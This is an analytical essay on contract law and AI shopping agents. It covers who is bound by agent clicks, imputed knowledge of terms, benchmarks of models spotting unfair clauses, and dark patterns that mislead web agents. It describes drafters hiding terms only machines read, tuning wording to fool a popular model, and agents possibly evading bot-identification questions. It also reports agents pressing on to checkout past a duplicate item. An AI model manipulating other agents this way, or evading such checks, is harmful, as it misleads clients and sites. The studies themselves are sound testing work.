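The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in 2024, which has no force until a country enacts it. Like UETA, it does not let anyone challenge a contract merely because an automated system made it without human review. Its rule on attribution is clearer than UETA's. The parties may agree on a procedure for attributing an automated action to someone. If they have not, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. This default does not depend on who programmed the system, so it avoids the puzzle about programming and use.

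Even when an action counts as the client's, the model law bars the other party from relying on it if the client could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew or ought to have known that she did not expect it. If the agent in Lisbon booked the room for two hundred nights instead of two, the site's operator should suspect a mistake and could not hold the client to the booking. The operator could probably still rely on the insurance purchase. The client may not have expected it, but many travellers buy cover, and the operator had no particular reason to think that she did not want it.

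English law reaches similar results without such a statute. In *Thornton*, the car-park case, Lord Denning treated the ticket machine as making an offer on behalf of the company that installed it. The Law Commission of England and Wales concluded in 2021 that existing contract law could cope with agreements that computer programs make and carry out. On this approach, an AI agent is a sophisticated means of communication, and what it communicates binds its client. The safeguards are the *Interfoto* rule on onerous terms and the law of mistake, under which nobody can accept an offer they know the other side made in error.

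*Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case that English lawyers often discuss, applied the law of mistake to two trading programs. After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, the programs traded at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, but the Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. Because the programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, the majority asked what the programmer had known or believed when he wrote them, and found that he had not been trying to exploit anyone's mistake. It is doubtful whether this method could work for an AI agent, because its developers do not write its responses in advance and could not say what it will do on a particular travel site.

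In the European Union, national law mostly governs how contracts are formed. Rida argues that an AI agent has no legal personality and that its user should be bound only when it acts within a mandate, the civil-law counterpart of authority. If the agent exceeds clear instructions, the contract is unenforceable against the user unless the agent appeared to have authority. This protects clients more than the tool view does, but it treats software as something like a representative while denying that it is a person. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a different approach in 2012, in a dispute over an airline's automated booking system. It held that declarations made through such a system mean what a human recipient would reasonably take them to mean, regardless of how the computer processes them. On that reasoning, an instruction that the other side never saw would not help the client much.

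Rida proposes letting the other side see the instruction. Under the EU's revised digital identity rules (eIDAS 2), people will be able to keep official electronic statements about themselves in a digital wallet. One of these might certify that a particular agent may spend up to €100 for a particular person, and a shop could check it before accepting an order. A shop that had checked could not claim to have been misled about the limit. Rida acknowledges that the system is still being introduced. A spending limit also would not by itself show whether the agent may agree to arbitration.

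Under EU law, the client could get back the €19 for the insurance in Lisbon whether or not her agent's click binds her. The Consumer Rights Directive requires a trader to get the consumer's express consent to any payment on top of the main price, and a box that the trader has already ticked does not count as consent. The same rule would apply if she had overlooked the box herself.

The European Commission has been considering whether automated contracts need their own rules. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts*, reported on a discussion paper the Commission prepared for a forum in October 2025. The paper described the risks of autonomous systems and unintended outcomes. Its options included bringing the UNCITRAL model law into EU law and issuing non-binding recommendations or voluntary contract terms. The Commission also ordered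 an outside study, due in 2026, to guide its next steps.

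## Does it matter that an agent can read every word?

American judges decide whether a customer had notice of online terms by considering what a reasonable person would have seen on the screen. Many of the details they weigh make no difference to software. A web page reaches the browser as text, with instructions about size, colour and position. A program that reads only the text finds a faint grey sentence as easily as a bold one. It would easily have found ClassPass's misplaced line in *Chabolla* or the licence notice below the download button in *Specht*.

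Not every AI agent reads pages this way. Cahill's *A Ghost at the Table* (2026), a law firm's guide to agents on cryptocurrency trading sites, describes three methods. Some agents use the page's code to find buttons and fields, but they may skip a pop-up window containing the terms. Others look at screenshots, so they can overlook or misread text as a person can. A third group bypasses the website and exchanges data with the business's computers through an application programming interface (API). These agents may never receive the terms unless the business makes acceptance a condition of access.

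Even an agent that reads the page's code usually finds only a sentence with a link, and must open another page to read the terms. In the United States, that sentence may be enough notice, because notice that terms exist generally counts as notice of what they contain. English law requires the drafter to draw attention to an onerous clause itself, so whether the agent followed the link would matter more there.

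### Robots that kept coming back

Courts first considered what a program's owner knows in disputes about robots that copied data from websites. The leading case is the Second Circuit's *Register.com, Inc. v. Verio, Inc.* (2004). Register.com sold internet domain names and had to let the public search a database of who had registered each one. Verio, a competitor in building websites, wrote a program that queried the database every day to find new registrants, then tried to sell them its services. Every reply from the database included a notice that anyone submitting a query agreed not to use the data for mass advertising by email. Register.com later extended the ban to post and telephone. Verio stopped the emails but kept sending letters and phoning, and Register.com sued.

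Verio argued that it had never agreed to the terms, because the notice appeared only after its robot had submitted a query and received the data. Judge Pierre Leval thought this argument might have been persuasive if Verio had made only a few queries. He compared Verio to a visitor who bites into an apple at a roadside stand, then sees a sign on the way out giving the price as 50 cents. The visitor may owe nothing for that apple, but he cannot come back several times a day and keep eating for free because the sign is visible only as he leaves. Leval also found it irrelevant that Verio had never clicked "I agree", because someone who takes a benefit knowing its conditions has accepted them.

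Verio had admitted that it knew the terms, so the court did not have to decide whether a company knows whatever its robot receives. The appeal also concerned a preliminary injunction, for which Register.com had to show only that it was likely to win. Judge Fred Parker, the third member of the panel, began drafting an opinion in Register.com's favour but changed his mind as he wrote, coming to doubt that the two companies had formed a contract. He died before the decision, and his colleagues attached his draft as an appendix.

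A trial judge in the Northern District of California went further in *Cairo, Inc. v. Crossmedia Services, Inc.* (2005). Both companies ran websites that helped shoppers find goods on sale nearby. Cairo's robots collected promotions from retailers' pages, some of which CrossMedia hosted. Nearly all of CrossMedia's pages carried a notice that using the site meant agreeing to its terms, which banned robots and required lawsuits to be brought in Chicago. Cairo's robots could not read the terms and did not report that there were any. CrossMedia complained by letter on 1 November 2004, and Cairo responded by asking a California court to declare that it had done nothing wrong.

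Judge James Ware dismissed the case because the clause about Chicago bound Cairo. Cairo admitted that it had known of the terms since the day before the letter, and CrossMedia alleged that Cairo's robots had kept visiting thousands of times a month. That would probably have been enough to bind Cairo, but Ware added that its "repeated and automated use" of the pages could justify imputing knowledge of the terms to it even before then. He cited *Register.com*, although Verio had admitted what it knew in that case. Ware marked his order "not for citation" and limited its findings to where the case should be heard. Samson points out in *Cairo, Inc. v. CrossMedia Services, Inc.* that Ware never says in the order where on the page the notice appeared. The notice's position would have been one of the main questions if the visitor had been human.

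Goldman's *Cairo v. Crossmedia Services* criticised both decisions. He thought that *Register.com* had confused agreement with quasi-contract, under which a person may have to pay for a benefit without having agreed to anything. In the apple stand example, fairness may require the visitor to pay for what he ate, but that does not mean he agreed to a clause on the back of the sign about where to sue. Goldman also objected that, on Ware's reasoning, every search engine would be bound by the terms of every site that its crawler visited repeatedly. Nixon Peabody's *Spiders Have to Play by the Rules* (2005) raised the same concern about owners of programs that do not read terms. The only justification Goldman could see was that Cairo might have configured its robot specifically for CrossMedia's site, which would make Cairo's ignorance of the terms less excusable.

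An AI agent on a single errand differs from these robots. In the Lisbon booking, the agent visited the travel site once and the client did not choose the site, so neither repeated visits nor deliberate targeting suggests that she knew its terms. A purchasing agent that orders from the same supplier every morning is much closer to Verio's robot. Even on a single errand, though, an AI agent can read the terms, which Cairo's robots could not do, so a court willing to impute knowledge through such robots might find it easier to do so through an agent.

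### The programmer's state of mind

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) contains the fullest judicial discussion of whose knowledge counts when software makes a contract. Maxime Boonen, a director of the trading firm B2C2, had written its software to use a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, if the exchange had too few orders to calculate a better price. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In April 2017 the exchange, Quoine, changed some passwords and neglected to update the program that supplied most of its orders. As orders dwindled, Quoine's system calculated that two customers trading with borrowed money might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which was Boonen's fallback price. In thirteen trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether.

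Quoine argued that the trades were void because B2C2 must have known that the buyers were making a mistake. But nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades until they were over. The majority therefore looked at what Boonen had known or should have known when he wrote the software. They would also have counted anything that he, or anyone running the software, learned before the trades. Otherwise a trader could discover a mistake and leave the program running to profit from it. They asked whether Boonen had realised that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and had set out to exploit that. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to protect B2C2 against unexpected events, so the trades stood.

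Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader who knew the circumstances of the trades would have understood. The morning after the trades, Boonen sent an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance thought it wrong to ignore such an obvious error merely because computers, which he called "outworkers, not overlords", had made the contracts.

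The case was about mistakes, not standard terms, but the two approaches would give different results if courts used them to decide what an AI agent's client knew. The engineers who built the agent had never heard of the hotel in Lisbon, so under the majority's approach, nobody would have known about a €500 charge for late arrival unless the client learned of it while the agent was working and let the agent continue. Mance's approach could treat her as knowing what a reasonable traveller would have known after being shown the same information as the agent. The trial judge had expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

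### What the client would be taken to know

The law might treat a client as knowing everything her agent processed. This would follow the rule for human agents in section 5.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. If an agent knows or has reason to know a fact that is material to his duties, the law generally treats his client as having notice of it. According to the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, the Eleventh Circuit relied on this rule in *Dye v. Tamko* (2018), a dispute over standard terms. Homeowners had hired roofers, who bought and opened packs of shingles with an arbitration clause printed on the wrapping. The homeowners never saw the wrapping, but the court sent them to arbitration.

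Applied to AI agents, this rule would make bad page design much less of a problem for drafters. If an agent had signed Katherine Chabolla up for her gym classes, ClassPass could have argued that she knew of the grey line under the Facebook button because the agent had read it, though she might still have won on assent. But browsewraps would become far more dangerous, because an agent that reads the whole page also reads the footer. If the agent's knowledge were the client's, a drafter could combine this with *Register.com* and argue that the client had accepted the terms by using the site, even though someone who made the same booking by hand would not be bound.

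The Restatement rule probably does not apply to software. The Restatement does not count a program as an agent, and according to Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, a machine cannot be one even when it acts as an intermediary. If the AI agent is only a tool, it has no knowledge that the law could impute to the client.

A court could still extend the rule by analogy, since clients should not be able to avoid knowledge of inconvenient facts by delegating to software. But a human agent has a duty to tell the client what matters, and the client may be able to sue if the agent does not. Cahill notes that software cannot owe such a duty or be liable for breaching it. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* suggests that the agent provider could be the client's legal agent instead. The client would then have someone to sue, but a judge would have to decide whether a company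 knows every sentence that passes through its servers. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for AI agents but that courts should adapt it rather than abandon it.

The existing exceptions would not help clients much. *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) describes one for knowledge that an agent acquires while acting entirely against the client's interests. An agent that picks a worse hotel because the agent's provider earns a commission has still found the client a room, so it has not acted entirely against her interests.

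Proof is also a problem. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes a commentator named Oliver, who warns that finding out what an AI program believed would be difficult, unpredictable and expensive for courts. An agent's log might show which text reached the model, but not whether that text affected the model's output.

A second possibility is that the client knows only what her agent reported to her. This is closer to the truth, but it makes the contract depend on a private conversation that the drafter cannot see, a problem the objective theory of assent is meant to avoid. It also rewards silence, since a client would be safest with an agent that never mentioned terms, and a provider could build one for her. Courts could limit this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as the Singapore Court of Appeal accepted they can in cases of mistake. That would cover a client who told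 her agent not to mention the terms, but probably not one who simply bought an agent that never mentioned them.

Judges could instead ignore what the agent read and consider whether the page would have given a human visitor proper notice. The British law firm Cripps takes roughly this view in *Artificial acceptance*, where it says the user is bound if the vendor took reasonable steps to disclose the terms and they comply with the law. According to Rida, a client's obligation under European law similarly depends partly on whether the site followed the required steps, including offering a chance to review and correct the order. Under this approach, a client who delegates a booking is still bound by well-presented terms but not by hidden ones.

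This seems the best of the three rules, if it keeps the existing exception for actual knowledge. If the agent tells the client about the €500 charge and she tells it to go ahead, she should not be able to complain that the type was too small. The drafter controls the page and often cannot tell whether a person is looking at it, so it is fair to judge the drafter by the page. The rule works less well when there is no page, as when an agent orders through an API. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* notes that such a system may provide strong evidence that the order went through but weak evidence of anything like traditional assent. Cahill raises the possibility of requiring agents to fetch and acknowledge a machine-readable copy of the terms before they can proceed.

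### Pages that demand a human, and text that only machines see

Drafters may try to avoid these questions by keeping agents away from the terms. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Now Shop and Pay; Regulators Race to Catch Up* (2026) reports that the law firm Sheppard Mullin suggested merchants use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software, to confirm that a human is present. Merchants could instead require users to explicitly authorise their agents to accept terms.

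Some sites make visitors solve a puzzle to show that they are human. If the client solves it herself and then sees the terms, the ordinary test for human readers applies. If her agent solves it, the site has good reason to believe that a person is there, and she can hardly object that no human saw the page. But a site that insists on human visitors should not be able to rely on faint or badly placed text because the visitor turned out to be a machine.

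Cahill describes sites that directly ask visitors whether they are AI agents. Visitors that answer yes get a separate set of rules, and the site reserves the right to suspend any that answer no and then behave like software. An agent that answered honestly would tell the drafter that it was dealing with a program, so a court might reasonably expect the terms to be in a form that a program can process and pass on. But agents may be able to evade the question, and the site will sometimes mistake people for agents.

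A drafter could also put terms in the page's code that never appear on the screen. A hidden copy of the public terms, laid out for easy processing, would be harmless and even useful. But suppose the hidden version of the Lisbon booking conditions included a €500 late-arrival charge that the visible version left out. If the law treated the client as knowing everything her agent had processed, she would owe the charge even though no human guest could have found it by looking at the page. She would owe nothing if judges went by what the page showed a human. The objective theory supports that result, because a drafter that hides a charge from people has no good reason to think they have agreed to it. The UNCITRAL model law's rule on unexpected actions would probably protect her as well.

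### Would terms improve if agents compared them?

Machine reading might also improve the terms themselves. Too few people now read terms to put pressure on sellers, as Bakos and his colleagues found. If most customers sent agents that read the terms and avoided bad ones, sellers with harsh terms would lose business, and Easterbrook's faith in competition would become more plausible. People who shopped for themselves would benefit too, as long as sellers offered everyone the same terms.

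For this to work, agents must know how much the terms matter to their clients. Suppose one Lisbon hotel costs €268 and charges €500 for arriving after midnight, while another costs €280 and has no such charge. If the client has a 5 per cent chance of arriving late, the charge adds €25 to the expected cost of the first hotel, so the second is the better deal. At 1 per cent it adds only €5, and the first is better. The agent might estimate the chance from the client's flight time, but putting a price on losing the right to sue is much harder. An agent told only to find the cheapest room under €300 will ignore both the late charge and the loss of that right.

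Comparing contracts also helps little when every seller uses the same clause. Darrow, a legal-technology company, claims that more than 75 per cent of major online services now require arbitration. An agent could tell its client about an arbitration clause, but in some markets it could not find her a service without one. A seller might drop the clause to attract customers whose agents object to it, but the extra sales would have to bring in more than the lawsuits cost.

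Drafters would adapt too. If many clients used agents built on the same model, a drafter could test different wordings on that model until it rated a harsh clause as acceptable. That weakness could affect millions of sales if the model were popular, whereas a human reader's mistake affects only one.

The argument that a few careful readers protect everyone holds only if sellers cannot tell those readers from other customers. Website operators can often detect automated visitors, and some already ask visitors whether they are bots. A seller could then offer mild terms to agents and keep the harsh ones for people who click through without an agent.

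## How well can AI agents spot a harmful clause?

Agents can push sellers towards better terms, or protect their clients from bad ones, only if they can tell which clauses are bad. Current models find most clauses of familiar types. They are less reliable at working out exactly what a clause provides, and they flag so many harmless clauses that most of their warnings may be wrong.

*Harmful Terms and Where to Find Them* (Tsai, Mangaokar et al., 2025) describes a site that offered a product called Tone Fit Pro free to anyone who paid for shipping. Under the site's terms, every buyer also subscribed to a fitness app for $86 a month, which the payment page did not mention. The site ran for at least a year without a warning from the major browsers. An agent could have found the subscription by reading the terms, but that takes several steps, and the agent can fail at any of them.

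### From a link to a warning

The agent first has to collect the documents. In the Lisbon booking, the booking conditions might link to a cancellation policy and the hotel's house rules, and the insurer's terms are on another site. Linked documents can be part of the contract even if the agent never opens them. Tsai and colleagues built a crawler that followed links with typical wording to further policy pages. It collected terms from 8,251 of 38,674 English-language shopping sites, about one in five. Some of the other sites may have had no terms, but that seems unlikely for most of them. *Demo* (2025), which introduces a reading tool called TOSense, criticises earlier systems for impractical assumptions about how such documents are structured.

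The agent then splits the text into clauses and works out what each one is about, such as cancellation, liability or arbitration. Splitting can separate a rule from its exception. *CLAUDETTE* (Lippi, Palka and colleagues, 2018) quotes a Dropbox clause that required all lawsuits to be filed in San Francisco. The next sentence exempted people in countries whose laws let consumers sue at home. A program that classifies one sentence at a time would flag the San Francisco clause to a client in Lisbon, even though the exception covers her.

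To tell whether a clause is unusual, the agent has to compare it with the terms of similar services. Of the 50 online contracts that Lippi and colleagues studied, 49 let the provider change the terms or the service unilaterally. The agent therefore learns little about a travel site from finding such a clause there, whereas the €500 late-arrival charge would stand out among hotel conditions.

Finally, the agent has to work out how the clause affects its client, for example by checking the late-arrival charge against her flight time. TermLens, a browser extension by Tsai and colleagues, does a little of this by leaving out charges that already appear on the payment page. It would warn a Tone Fit Pro buyer about the subscription but not about the shipping fee, which she can already see. *Let's Measure the Elephant in the Room* (2025) presents PoliAnalyzer, which compares privacy policies with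 what users expect to happen to their data.

### CLAUDETTE and the contract datasets

CLAUDETTE was an early attempt to automate the search for unfair consumer terms. Lawyers and computer scientists in Italy marked up the terms of 50 platforms, including Airbnb, Netflix and Spotify, for eight kinds of clause that European law might treat as unfair, such as limits on liability, compulsory arbitration and browsewrap clauses. The researchers dropped very short fragments, and 1,032 of the remaining 9,414 sentences (11 per cent) contained a potentially unfair clause.

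The researchers tested each system on one contract after training it on the others. Their best system combined five classifiers by vote. It found 80 per cent of the potentially unfair sentences (its recall), and 83 per cent of the sentences it flagged were potentially unfair (its precision). Its F1, a combined score that is high only when both measures are high, was 0.81. The classifiers relied largely on word patterns, and "sole discretion" and "any time" were among the most useful. According to *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026), researchers have since extended the approach to other languages.

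Two datasets from 2021 test how well models read business contracts. The Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD) contains 510 contracts from public filings with the US securities regulator. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of special training marked the passages that belonged to 41 categories, such as governing law or a cap on liability. For each category, a model has to find the relevant passage or report that the contract has none.

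ContractNLI, by Yuta Koreeda and Christopher Manning, tests whether a model can decide if a non-disclosure agreement supports a given statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. This is closer to what a client wants to know, such as whether she can cancel without paying. Koreeda and Manning found that exceptions that reverse a general rule made the task harder.

### Results with recent models

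*Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2025) tested five OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, on CLAUDETTE's sentences, with instructions but no special training. The models caught 89 to 92 per cent of the unfair clauses, but only 29 to 43 per cent of the clauses they flagged were unfair.

BERT, a much smaller and older model that the researchers had trained on the task, scored far higher, with precision and recall both at 89 per cent. But the published figures are consistent only if about half the clauses in BERT's test set were unfair, while the OpenAI models were tested on the natural mix, in which 11 per cent were unfair. At the same error rates, BERT's precision on the natural mix would be about 49 per cent, not much above o3-mini's 43.

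Training helped more in the shopping study. Tsai and colleagues sorted unfavourable financial terms into 22 types and tested models on 245 clauses, about half of them unfavourable. With only a simple description of what to look for, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 59 per cent of the harmless clauses. A list of the types reduced this to 34 per cent, and training on 244 labelled examples reduced it to 2.3 per cent. The trained version still caught 92 per cent of the unfavourable clauses.

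Business contracts have proved harder. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on CUAD, and the best, GPT-4.1 mini, had an F1 score of 0.64. An answer counted as correct only if it covered the whole marked passage. GPT-4.1 mini did well on common clauses such as governing law but scored close to zero on several rarer ones, including the notice a party must give to stop a contract renewing. That is the detail a person with an unwanted subscription most needs.

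*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tested newer models on all 510 CUAD contracts. GPT-5.2 missed 11.6 per cent of the clauses that were present and wrongly reported 11.8 per cent of the absent ones as present. Gemini 3 Flash missed 4.5 per cent but wrongly reported 19.1 per cent. Since about 70 per cent of CUAD's questions have no matching clause, GPT-5.2's 11.8 per cent amounts to three or four spurious clauses per contract. Some of these may be real passages that the model put in the wrong category.

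Even when GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash found the right clause, about half of each model's descriptions of it differed from the experts' version in an amount, date, condition or exception. This figure is uncertain because another AI model did the marking, under strict rules, and no human experts checked it. The differences between kinds of clause are probably more informative. Both models were wrong roughly 30 per cent of the time about dates and deadlines, and 65 to 70 per cent of the time about amounts and obligations.

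Results on privacy policies also depend heavily on the task. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the policies of ten popular apps. When the models checked for the disclosures that Article 13 of the EU's data protection law requires, their F1 scores ranged from 85 to 94 per cent, against 48 per cent for an older specialised tool. When they looked for statements that contradicted each other, at best 26 per cent of their findings were correct. GPT-5.2 reached that figure when the researchers explained what counted as a contradiction, up from 9 per cent with a bare instruction.

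An agent told only to "check for anything bad" is likely to raise many false alarms. It should do better with a list of clause types and their definitions, though a list can leave out new kinds of harmful clause.

These studies probably understate what the newest models can do, because developers have released stronger models since. But the tests are easier than a real errand in one respect, because the researchers give the model the document and tell it to read. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) comes closer to real use. In one task, a user in a hurry asks an agent to sign a lease unread. The agent fails if it signs without reviewing the terms or without warning the user. This tests whether the agent is careful, but not whether it can spot a harmful clause.

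### Clause types and legal effects

A program can label a clause correctly without determining its legal effect. Lippi and colleagues called most of their clauses "potentially unfair" for this reason. Under the EU directive on unfair terms, a clause that was not individually negotiated is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Only a competent body, such as a court, can decide whether a particular clause meets that test. The decision may also depend on circumstances outside the text. For example, letting either side end the contract at any time may be fair for a free news site, but not for a shop where customers would lose apps they had paid for.

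The same clause can also have different effects in different places. CLAUDETTE's scheme classes a clause as clearly unfair if it makes a consumer arbitrate in a foreign country. Unfair clauses do not bind European consumers, but an American court may well enforce this one. To tell the Lisbon client what an arbitration clause means for her, the agent needs to know where she lives, which law applies and whether she is travelling as a consumer or on business.

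Two clauses can also affect each other. In *Trimble v. Entrata*, the American case about tenants paying rent online, the arbitration clause failed because another clause let the drafter change the terms without notice. A classifier could label both clauses correctly and still leave the tenants wrongly believing that they had lost their right to sue.

Tsai and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whether a term could cost the customer money, and they say they are not judging legal fairness. Their list of unfavourable terms includes making the buyer pay return postage, which is common in online shopping. A client would want to know about that term, but would be misled if they took "unfavourable" to mean "unlawful". For most errands, an agent can reasonably report what a clause would cost and leave open whether a court would enforce it.

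### Why most warnings can be wrong

An agent that seems accurate can still give mostly false warnings, because harmful clauses are rare. Suppose a set of terms has 60 clauses, 2 of them harmful to the client, and an agent catches 90 per cent of harmful clauses and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. On average it gives 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 correct warnings and 58 × 0.05 = 2.9 false ones, so about 38 per cent of its warnings are correct. If 20 of the 60 clauses were harmful, the same agent would give an average of 18 correct warnings and 2 false ones.

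The table applies error rates from the two studies of consumer terms to the same 60 clauses. The 15 per cent false-alarm rate for o3-mini follows from its published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Detector | Harmful clauses caught | Harmless clauses flagged | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 90% | 5% | 1.8 | 2.9 | 38% |
| Illustration with fewer false alarms | 90% | 1% | 1.8 | 0.6 | 76% |
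| o3-mini, untrained (Juttu and colleagues) | 91% | 15% | 1.8 | 8.7 | 17% |
| GPT-4o with a list of types (Tsai and colleagues) | 97% | 34% | 1.9 | 20.0 | 9% |
| GPT-4o, trained (Tsai and colleagues) | 92% | 2.3% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 58% |

Every detector catches nearly all the harmful clauses, so the number of correct warnings hardly changes from row to row, but the false-alarm rate varies. An agent that catches 90 per cent of the harmful clauses can flag no more than about 3 per cent of the harmless ones if at least half its warnings are to be correct.

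Agents can also flag harmless clauses. If errors are independent, an agent that wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless clauses will raise at least one false alarm in about 95 per cent of sets of terms made up of 60 harmless clauses. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent, the figure is about 45 per cent.

False-alarm rates also depend on which harmless clauses a test includes. Tsai and colleagues ran TermLens on 1.9 million terms and flagged 10,150. In their earlier test, TermLens wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of harmless terms, a rate that would have produced more than 40,000 false warnings here. The false-alarm rate on the larger set must have been about half a per cent or less, perhaps because many ordinary clauses look nothing like a financial trap. The lower rate is encouraging for agents, but the researchers did not measure how many harmful terms TermLens missed among the 1.9 million.

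A developer can reduce false alarms by making the agent flag only clear cases, but it will then miss more harmful clauses. In *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, Tekin (2026) took the opposite approach, setting an older model, RoBERTa, to aim for 90 per cent recall, and got many false alarms. The model found 82 per cent of the marked passages, with a precision of 8 per cent. It also returned at least one passage for 45 per cent of the questions that had no answer in the contract.

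A second check may work better. Yadav and Gurugubelli had several copies of Google's small Gemma 4 model challenge and defend each finding before a final decision. On 120 contracts, this cut the number of reported clauses that weren't actually there from 524 to 287, and the system missed slightly fewer real ones. If a similar check removed 45 per cent of the false warnings in the 60-clause example, just over half of the remaining warnings would be correct. But the check in the study barely reduced errors about what a clause provides, from 642 to 641.

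### What it costs to read the terms

A person reading 250 words a minute would need 52 minutes to read terms of 13,000 words. Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. The same terms are roughly 17,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues list GPT-4.1's 2025 price as $2 per million tokens read and $8 per million written. At that price, reading the terms once and writing a 1,000-token report would cost about 4 cents. Prices vary between models, but even at ten times those rates the total would be about 40 cents.

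Careful reading costs more. An agent that asked a separate question about each of CUAD's 41 clause types, sending the whole document each time, would spend about $1.40 on reading alone at GPT-4.1's price. Providers also charge for the text that some models generate when they reason at length before answering, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning would add 8 cents. All of these costs multiply when an errand involves several sets of terms.

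These sums are still small compared with a €268 hotel room or a €500 late-arrival charge. Price is therefore a weak reason to skip reading the terms when an agent buys something substantial, although it might matter for a firm whose agents make thousands of tiny purchases. For most clients, delay and the time spent on false warnings are probably bigger problems.

### What a careful reading can still miss

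An agent may describe one document correctly but miss another that governs the same purchase. The Lisbon hotel's late-arrival charge might be in its house rules instead of the booking conditions, behind a link that the crawler did not recognise. If the agent then reported "I found no unusual charges", it would mislead the client. The agent should list the documents it read and any that it could not open.

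Terms also change after the agent has read them. Tsai and colleagues collected one clause that lets Brevo, a marketing-software company, apply some price rises retroactively, and another that lets it move a customer to a higher plan without prior notice. The agent could flag such clauses at sign-up, but it could not know the new price. It would have to return and compare versions, which takes little work but only happens if someone has set the agent to do it.

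Spurious clauses are easier to deal with. A developer can make the agent quote the passage behind each warning and have ordinary software check that those words appear in the document. This catches invented text, but not a real clause that the agent has misread. Yadav and Gurugubelli suspect that models sometimes replace the amount in a contract with one common in such contracts. An agent might likewise report that a hotel allows free cancellation until the day before arrival because many hotels do.

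An omitted exception is harder to catch, because everything the agent quotes may be genuine. In Yadav and Gurugubelli's tests, missing conditions accounted for 24 per cent of the content errors by Qwen3-32B, an open model. GPT-5.2 more often added conditions that were not there. Suppose the hotel's rules read: "Late arrival is free of charge, except after midnight, when a fee of €500 applies." An agent that reports "late arrival is free" has found the right clause and could quote its first six words accurately. But a client landing at 11.30 p.m. would be worse off than with no report, because she would have no reason to check the rules.

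## How do deceptive page designs get agents to agree?

An agent that reads terms well can still accept things its client does not want, because many unwanted agreements come from the layout of the page. In the Lisbon booking, the agent left the pre-ticked insurance box alone and never read the policy. In 2010, the designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" for designs like this one, which steer people into choices they did not intend, such as buying an extra or sharing their data.

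Experiments published since September 2025 show that dark patterns, many of which exploit human weaknesses such as haste and embarrassment, can also work on AI agents. Their results differ on whether agents are more susceptible than people, and they provide very little evidence about how models released in 2026 handle consent boxes or terms.

### Where agents go wrong

*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that most agents work in a loop. The agent captures the page, a language model plans the next action, and the agent carries it out. The loop repeats until the model judges that the task is finished. A dark pattern can cause an error at any of these steps.

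Pre-ticked boxes often cause an error in planning. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 deceptive designs, including this one, each on its own imitation of a shop, social network or video site. Agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both detected a ticked box for sharing information and left it ticked. In one log, the model reasoned that the box was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one". It apparently treated the tick as a part of the form that somebody had already completed.

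Bundled consent combines something the client wants with something she doesn't. In another of these tests, the agent had to subscribe to a content creator on a page that also asked, in confusing language, for consent to personalised advertising. An agent running GPT-4o agreed to the advertising because it thought it had to in order to subscribe.

When a page hides the way to refuse, whether an agent is deceived depends on how it perceives the page. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) tested pop-up advertisements, some with a faint cross for closing them. Two agents that see only screenshots fell for about a third of the pop-ups. Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a browser, also reads the page's code and draws a box around each element it can click. It fell for at most 7 per cent with any of the three models it ran.

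But the boxes caused errors when an advertisement imitated a working button. Some boxes enclosed the button but left out the small word "Advertisement" above it. With two of the three models, Browser Use fell for more than half of the disguised advertisements, compared with 16 per cent for the screenshot-only agents.

Trick wording can mislead a model even when the model recognises the trick. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) describes a page that asked whether the user opposed *not* allowing the company to share personal data. The model identified the double negative as deceptive and worked out that opposing "not allowing" meant allowing. It then chose "yes", which permitted the sharing it was trying to prevent.

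False urgency also influences agents through their reasoning. In a task to buy the best air fryer, a pop-up warned that one product would soon be gone forever. With a small reasoning budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and chose a different product. With a much larger budget, it also closed the pop-up, but later treated the message as a possible sign that the product was worthwhile and bought it.

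Some sites add items to the basket or reveal charges late. In tests by Tang and colleagues, Claude 3.7 noticed a duplicate item in its basket but went to the checkout anyway. The researchers attribute this to a drive to finish the task, because agents tended to skip any correction that required extra steps. When charges appear late, the agent compares prices before it has all of them. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a shop whose search results gave the price of a product's basic version, while the price of the version the client needed was on the product's own page. GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 OpenAI model, made the wrong purchase in 35 of 60 attempts, each time choosing the product with the delayed price.

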